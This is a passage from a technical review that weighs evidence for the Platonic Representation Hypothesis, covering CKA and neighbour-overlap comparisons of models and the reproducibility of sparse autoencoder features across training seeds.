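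That seems right, although their own evidence is weak in places. LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA each had only three model sizes, too few for any trend to be statistically significant. They predicted that correcting each pair of layers before taking the maximum would preserve the LLaMA-1 trend, but this also reversed it, to −0.88. The results also depend on a minor step in preparing the data, in which Huh and colleagues cut off extreme values before comparing representations. When Shi and colleagues left out this step for the middle layers of BLOOMZ, the trend in CKA went from 0.70 to −1.00 and the trend in neighbour overlap from 0.84 to −0.92. Neighbour overlap is therefore less robust than the correction for width and depth made it seem.

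*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) raises a different objection. Neighbour overlap is local and ignores exact distances, while CKA is global and depends on them, so when the two give different results, the comparison can't show which of these differences is responsible. The paper therefore uses a global measure that ignores exact distances. It is based on the minimum spanning tree, the shortest set of links that joins all the items, and the score is the share of links that two models' trees have in common. After the same correction as before, this score rose with the models' ability much as neighbour overlap did, and the two scores had a rank correlation of 0.968 across the 204 pairs of models.

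Next, they gave each shared link or neighbour a weight that depends on how well the two models agree about its length:

w = exp(−|log d_A − log d_B| / τ).

Here d_A and d_B are the distances in the two models, after rescaling, and τ sets the tolerance. If the distances differ by 10%, the weight is 0.91 for τ = 1 and 0.39 for τ = 0.1. With τ = 0.1, neighbour overlap kept 39.2% of its original value and tree overlap kept 34.9%. Scores must fall as the tolerance shrinks, so the drop alone is weak evidence. But as the tolerance shrank, the scores also rose less with the models' ability, which supports the view that models agree about relations more than about distances.

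The evidence that this agreement is global is weaker. Shi and colleagues point out that a minimum spanning tree always links each item to its nearest neighbour. In the five-picture example, Model A's tree links cat to dog, dog to car, car to truck and truck to ship. Model B's tree is the same except that it links dog to ship instead of dog to car. The trees share three of their four links, all between nearest neighbours. They differ in the only link between the animals and the vehicles, which is the global part of the tree.

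In real pairs of vision and language models, about 88% of the shared links were nearest-neighbour links. The other links matched more often than by chance, but Shi and colleagues could not establish that they matched better in larger models.

*Back into Plato's Cave* (2026), as Shi and colleagues summarize it, found that neighbour overlap between vision and language models collapses on larger sets of items and concluded that the shared structure is coarse. With more items, an item's ten nearest neighbours are more similar to it, so the test becomes finer. When Shi and colleagues enlarged a set of captioned photographs from 256 to 16,384, the median overlap between vision and language models fell from 0.091 to 0.0085. The overlap expected by chance fell faster, so the measured overlap rose from about 2 times the chance level to about 14 times. The models therefore still agree at the finer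 scale, but on less than one neighbour in a hundred. When the number of neighbours compared grew in proportion to the number of items, the overlap stayed nearly constant.

A vision model and a language model may therefore both place a beach photograph near other beach photographs but have little in common in how they arrange the photographs within that group. Earlier image classifiers trained from different seeds showed the same pattern on a smaller scale, with representations that matched much more closely for categories than for individual pictures.

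### Shared data and shared design

The agreement that remains after these corrections may come from similarities in how the models were built and trained, rather than from the structure of the world. Most large language models are transformers trained on much the same web text, and Huh and colleagues concede that researchers' shared aims and hardware may have pushed models towards similar designs.

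In the measurements on growing sets of photographs, each doubling of the set cut neighbour overlap by about a third between a vision model and a language model, by about 14% between two vision models, and by under 1% between two copies of a Pythia model trained from different seeds. Overlap due to chance alone would halve. The models most alike in design and training data kept the most agreement at fine scales, but the Pythia copies share both, so this comparison can't show which of the two matters.

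Untrained networks can help separate the effects of architecture from those of training, because they have learned nothing. In *Convergence Without Understanding*, Usama and Chang (2026) compared language models on 800 problems in mathematics, science, common sense and popular misconceptions. They report an average similarity (CKA) of 0.864 between untrained, randomly initialized models and 0.612 between trained ones, and conclude that much of the apparent convergence comes from architecture.

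An untrained language model represents each word as a random vector, and random high-dimensional vectors are nearly orthogonal. Its attention is close to uniform, so its activation at the end of a problem is roughly an average of the word vectors. The dot product of two such averages mostly depends on how many words the problems share. Any two untrained transformers would therefore represent the same problems as similar, even if they shared no concepts. This is only a plausible mechanism, but it would explain why a high CKA between models is poor evidence that they have learned the same things.

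Training could replace the similarity based on shared words with another kind, and the total might fall even as the models learned the same concepts. The 0.864 therefore doesn't show how much of the similarity between trained models is due to architecture. CKA between trained models also varies a great deal within the study. When Usama and Chang grouped the problems by difficulty, it was between 0.830 and 0.897, about the same as for untrained models. None of these values is corrected for width, although several of the models have representations with more dimensions than there were problems.

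To establish that architecture makes models alike, we would want to know whether untrained models from the same family are more alike than untrained models from different families, and whether the same pairs remain the most alike after training. Even if both were true, architecture could hardly explain the match between vision and language models, because nothing in an untrained network links a photograph of a beach to the word "sand".

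Shared training data is harder to rule out as an explanation. Bangachev and colleagues found that language models and text-embedding models, which turn a text into a single representation, agree more closely about common words than about rare ones. The disagreement shrinks roughly with the square root of a word's frequency, as statistical error would. This fits the Platonic view, in which more data bring each model nearer to the truth. But it fits equally well with the view that models agree because they share data, since their training sets are most likely to contain the same sentences about common words. People also choose what to photograph and what to write about it, so even a vision model and a language model learn from data that people have already selected.

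The training objective also affects alignment. Joint-embedding predictive architectures (JEPAs) learn to predict the representation of missing data instead of the data themselves. *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (2026) reports that a text JEPA with 109 million weights matched vision models better than language models 660 times larger did. If so, increasing size is only one way to improve alignment, and ordinary next-word prediction is a slow way to achieve it.

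### Similar representations and different answers

Usama and Chang also tested whether similar representations go with similar answers. They split each model's layers at the point where a linear probe could first predict, better than chance, whether the model would answer correctly. The average CKA between models was 0.875 before that point and 0.274 after it. The models seem to encode a problem in similar ways and then diverge as they produce an answer.

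The models' representations were more alike on problems that most models got wrong (0.897) than on those that most got right (0.830). This held clearly for science and popular misconceptions, but the difference was negligible for common sense and reversed for mathematics. Pairs of models that gave different answers had a higher CKA (0.951) than pairs that gave the same answer (0.906). The scores are uncorrected, so these small differences may not mean much. Still, they are hard to read as evidence that more similar representations lead models to agree more often.

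In another test, a probe trained to predict whether one model's answers were correct had 66% accuracy on other models, compared with 62.9% for always guessing the more common outcome. When Usama and Chang removed the directions the probe used, only 1.5% to 5.5% of answers changed, depending on the procedure. The models have a little information about their own correctness in common, but it seems to have little effect on their answers.

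### What a shared geometry is about

One philosophical objection is that two models with exactly the same geometry might still represent different things, because distances don't determine what a representation is about. In 1927, Bertrand Russell argued that science gives us knowledge only of the world's structure. The mathematician Max Newman replied a year later that this would be almost no knowledge at all, since any collection with enough members can be arranged to have a given structure.

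As a simple case, suppose a network represents the blick objects with one unit for colour. Swapping blue and red throughout, so that the unit is +1 for red and −1 for blue, leaves every distance and dot product between objects unchanged. We therefore can't tell from the geometry alone which end of the scale is blue, and have to see which objects went in.

When researchers compare models, they decide which inputs count as the same item, such as a picture and its caption. The score measures agreement given that decision. In their colour study, Huh and colleagues had to rotate and flip the colour arrangements from language and photographs to line them up with human perception.

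One reply is that a rich structure can match another in very few ways. The colour scale can be flipped because it is so symmetrical, but a map of thousands of objects with uneven distances may have only one good match. Huh and colleagues suggest that this may be why researchers can sometimes translate between languages, or between styles of picture, without any paired examples. This is a reasonable answer to the practical worry, but it doesn't show that the shared structure describes objects rather than the habits of people who photograph and describe them. Showing that would require an account of how representations connect to the world, such as through what causes them or how a system uses them. The idealized proof doesn't include one, and Huh and colleagues allow that an event in it may be just an index that links observations.

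### How much room is left

Given these results, it would be very surprising if two strong models sorted ordinary photographs or sentences in unrelated ways. Their concepts are more likely to conflict over fine distinctions, unusual inputs and new words. Two models could still conflict over new words even if their representations matched very closely.

Suppose two models encode the shape, colour and size of the eight blick objects. One uses ±3 for shape, ±2 for colour and ±1 for size, and the other swaps the values for shape and colour. In both models, each object's nearest neighbour is the same object in the other size, so the neighbour overlap for k = 1 is 1. CKA is 73/98, or about 0.74, and a linear map translates each representation exactly into the other. Each model then gives a new object the label of the nearest of the four training objects. In the first model, a red triangle is at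 a distance of 4 from the blue triangle and 6 from the red square, so the model labels it "blick". In the second model the distances are reversed, so the label is "not a blick". The models disagree about all four unseen objects for the same reason.

The 100 copies of BERT began fine-tuning with identical representations of every sentence, yet they came to differ widely in how they treated swapped subjects and objects. A shared representation is therefore not enough to make models draw the same conclusion from ambiguous examples. Most of the copies had no consistent rule, though, so they aren't evidence that large models form rival concepts that are each coherent.

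## Different feature lists drawn from the same language model

Neighbour overlap and CKA compare whole representations, so they can't identify the individual concepts in a model. Researchers often look for those with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that rewrites a model's activity as a combination of a few entries from a long list. They call the entries features and describe each one by the text that activates it, such as percentage signs or adverbs like "often". SAEs can give different lists for the same model, so different lists from two models don't by themselves show that the models have different concepts.

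### How a sparse autoencoder works

Many units in a language model respond to several unrelated things. A common explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has units. It can do this by giving each feature its own direction, or combination of units, as long as only a few features are present at once. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is meant to recover these directions.

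Let h be the model's activity at one layer for one word. The SAE computes

z = σ(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec.

Here z has one entry per feature, and almost all of its entries are zero. Each column of W_dec is a feature's direction, and ĥ adds up the directions of the active features in the amounts given by z. Training adjusts the weights W and the constants b to reduce

‖h − ĥ‖² + α · R(z),

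where the first term is the reconstruction error and R(z) is a penalty with weight α. In one standard design, the activation function σ is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, and R(z) is the sum of the entries, known as an L1 penalty. A TopK SAE instead keeps only the k largest entries and needs no penalty.

A sparse autoencoder is also a learner. It trains on the language model's activations, which many different lists of features can fit about equally well. Its inductive bias comes from its activation function, sparsity penalty, number of features and random seed.

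### Two runs on one model

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs on the same model with the same data, changing only the seed that sets the SAEs' starting weights. For Llama 3 8B, two lists of 131,000 features shared only 30% of their features. For the much smaller Pythia-160M, two lists of about 33,000 features shared 42%.

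The order of the features in a list is arbitrary, so Paulo and Belrose first paired features across lists. Each feature has an encoder vector (a row of W_enc), which detects it, and a decoder vector (a column of W_dec), which gives its direction. They found the one-to-one pairing with the highest average cosine similarity between encoder vectors, then did the same for decoder vectors. They counted a feature as shared if it had the same partner in both pairings and both cosine similarities were at least 0.7.

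The features without a match were often easy to interpret. One run on Pythia had a feature for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. The feature paired with it in the other run responded to characters inside longer words. Even with nine runs, about 35% of the features in a typical list did not appear in any other list.

ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty agreed more across seeds than TopK SAEs, even when similar numbers of features were active. Longer lists agreed less. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) reports matches for 91.8% of the features in lists of 512, 87.0% in lists of 4,096 and 54.5% in lists of 32,768. The longest lists also allowed twice as many active features, and Paulo and Belrose found that this also reduces agreement.

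Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, are more optimistic, reporting an average correlation of 0.80 between matched features from TopK SAEs on language models. This conflicts less with the other results than it seems, because an average can be high even when many features have no good match. For example, if 60% of features matched at 0.98 and the rest at 0.53, the average would be 0.80.

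### Unstable features in a shared space

In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK SAEs on one layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 features. They called a feature stable if at least 95% of the other SAEs had a match for it, and unstable if at most 5% did. About 52% of the features were stable and 10% were unstable. ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty had 81% stable features and only 0.3% unstable ones, but they accounted for less of the variation in GPT-2's activity (83%, compared with 89% for TopK).

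The stable features carried most of the useful information. When Gerasimov and colleagues removed random groups of them, the reconstruction and GPT-2's next-word predictions both got much worse. Removing four times as many unstable features, to compensate for how rarely they are active, did far less harm. Unstable features tended to respond to spelling, such as "Tor" at the start of a word, while stable ones more often responded to phrases or grammatical roles.

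The unstable features were also less random as a group than they were individually. The main directions that they spanned in one run accounted well for the unstable features in other runs. Two runs can cover the same space with different vectors, as a simple case in a plane shows. One run might use the perpendicular vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1), and another the same pair turned by 45°, (0.71, −0.71) and (0.71, 0.71). The point (3, 1) is 3 of the first vector plus 1 of the second, or 1.41 and 2.83 of the turned ones. Both descriptions are exact, yet no vector has a cosine above 0.71 with any vector in the other pair. (If entries can't be negative, each list also needs the opposite vectors to cover the whole plane.)

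A cosine of 0.707 would just pass the 0.7 threshold, but in three dimensions it is possible for no pair of vectors to reach it. The vectors (2/3, 2/3, 1/3), (−2/3, 1/3, 2/3) and (1/3, −2/3, 2/3) are perpendicular and span the same space as the three coordinate axes, but none has a cosine above 0.67 with any axis.

Gerasimov and colleagues tested this explanation on artificial data with 100 known features in 32 dimensions, placing 20 of the features in a single plane. The SAEs recovered the other 80 almost perfectly in every run, but the features in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. This shows that the mechanism can cause instability, but not that it causes all the instability in real models. In GPT-2, the space shared by the unstable features is low-dimensional only in a relative sense, since they effectively used about 60% of the available dimensions, compared with 80%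 for the stable features.

The plane also suggests why an L1 penalty makes the learned features depend less on the seed. TopK with k = 2 scores both pairs equally for the point (3, 1), because each needs two entries. The L1 penalty adds up the entries, which gives 4 for the first pair and 4.24 for the turned one. For the point (3, 2), which is closer to the diagonal, the sums are 5 and 4.24. The best pair under L1 therefore depends on where the data lie.

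Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found an exception to the rule that stable features matter most. In some models, a few enormous values concentrate up to 99.9% of the variation in activity along a single direction, and each TopK run builds this direction from a different set of features. Researchers often rank features by how much removing each one worsens the model's predictions. By this ranking, about 47 of the top 50 features in the affected models had no match in another run, compared with about 27 of 50 chosen at random.

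Delisle and Tan then removed this direction before training and added it back afterwards. The share of top-50 features with a match rose from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%. The features that had built the direction were only about 1% of each list, so the result is compatible with what Gerasimov and colleagues found for large random groups. Even with this change, only 44–68% of all features had a match.

### Identifiable sparse autoencoders

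Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, call an SAE nearly identifiable if any two runs on unlimited data would give almost the same list and almost the same active entries for each input, apart from the order and signs of the features. They prove that a stable list doesn't guarantee this, using an example much like the plane above. If the list contains all four vectors, one SAE can describe (3, 1) with one pair while another SAE with the same list uses the other pair.

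They then give conditions under which two SAEs must nearly agree. Both must reconstruct the activity closely, and features must occur in varied combinations and amounts. The features active on any two typical inputs must also be nearly perpendicular, in the sense that

(1 − δ)‖z‖² ≤ ‖W_dec z‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖z‖²

for some small δ and every z that uses only those features. The list of four vectors fails this test. The difference between the two descriptions of (3, 1) has ‖z‖² = 9 + 1 + 8 + 2 = 20, but W_dec z is zero because both descriptions give the same point.

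Nelson and colleagues changed the TopK design in three steps to bring it closer to these conditions. The table shows the average cosine similarity between matched features, then the overlap in active features (the number active in both runs divided by the number active in either).

| Design | Artificial data | Pythia-160M |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary TopK | 0.61, 0.11 | 0.81, 0.40 |
| Negative entries allowed | 0.94, 0.49 | 0.87, 0.63 |
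| Also a penalty on similar features that are active together | 0.93, 0.49 | 0.86, 0.53 |
| Also an encoder with several steps | 1.00, 1.00 | 0.80, 0.38 |

The full design was almost perfectly reproducible on artificial data but slightly less reproducible than ordinary TopK on Pythia. Its reconstruction error was 0.001 on the artificial data and 0.148 on Pythia, and the theorem guarantees close agreement only when this error is small. Nelson and colleagues suspect that the training procedure is the main cause.

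In *Beyond SAEs*, Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026) dropped the encoder and solved for the best sparse combination separately for each input. Matched features had an average cosine similarity of 0.84 across four fairly small vision and language models, 17.6% above the average of six types of SAE but only 1.9% above the best. On artificial data, methods whose features agreed more across seeds also came closer to the true features.

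A reproducible list of features may still not be the only correct one. A ReLU SAE had a single feature for beer bottles, while the new method had separate features for bottle necks, bubbles and beer in glasses. Two methods could each reproduce its own list every time and still divide a model's activity at different levels of detail, as the Clock and approximate cosets do for modular addition.

### Agreement hidden by superposition

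SAEs can also reveal agreement that does not show up in other comparisons. Suppose each unit in one network represents one feature, while each unit in another mixes three unrelated features equally. The highest correlation between units in the two networks is 1/√3, or about 0.58, even though both networks represent the same features. With n features per mixed unit, the highest correlation is 1/√n.

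In *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment*, Longon, Klindt and Khosla (2025) trained pairs of small networks from different seeds to represent 64 features with 8, 16 or 32 units. The two networks in each pair arranged their shared features differently. With 16 or 32 units, the networks matched much better when compared by their SAE features instead of their units. With 8 units they matched worse, perhaps because the two networks had fewer features in common.

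The researchers repeated the comparison on pairs of image classifiers trained from different seeds. SAE features matched better than units did in both tested layers of a vision transformer and in a late layer of a ResNet-50, but worse in the ResNet's middle layer. Superposition could therefore partly explain why Li and colleagues found no counterpart for so many units in ImageNet networks. But nobody knows these classifiers' true features, and Longon and colleagues acknowledge that the SAEs may have constructed new representations instead of separating existing features.

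Superposition can also leave two networks with no linear map between them, as in the earlier compass example, where each network fitted four labels into two dimensions. Suppose an SAE for each network listed the four label directions and allowed one active feature per picture. The two lists would match perfectly, because the same pictures would activate the same features. But the comparison would not show that cats are closer to dogs in one network and to trucks in the other. Comparing SAE features can therefore miss a real difference between networks, as well as show one that doesn't exist.

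### What a difference between lists can show

Two different feature lists from one model can't be evidence that the model has two incompatible sets of concepts, because both describe the same activity and the same answers. When the lists come from different models, some of the mismatch will also come from how the features were extracted. A researcher with one list per model might find a feature for Supreme Court citations in only one list and conclude that the other model lacks the concept, when a second extraction run on that model might have found it.

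To allow for this, researchers would need several SAEs for each model. If lists from the same model share 42% of their features and lists from different models share 40%, there is little sign that the models differ. If lists from different models share only 10%, the difference probably comes from the models. Directions in separate models aren't directly comparable, so both figures would have to come from matching features by the inputs that activate them. Sun and Toneva's congruity test sets the same kind of baseline by first comparing each network with its own variants. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, recommends reporting how stable features are across seeds as well as the reconstruction error.

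Researchers could also compare only the stable features, the spaces that the unstable ones span, or quantities that don't depend on particular features. *PhysSAE* (2026), which studies networks that solve physics equations, reports an average cosine similarity of only about 0.35 between matched features from different SAE runs. However, causal effects were similarly localized across networks trained from different seeds.

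A convincing description of a feature does not replace these checks. Gerasimov and colleagues also trained SAEs on an untrained copy of GPT-2, and few of the features were stable. Automatically written descriptions of the features could still score highly at predicting which texts would activate them, even though the network had learned nothing.

Even a difference that passed these checks would show only that the models encode different things, not that they would give different answers.
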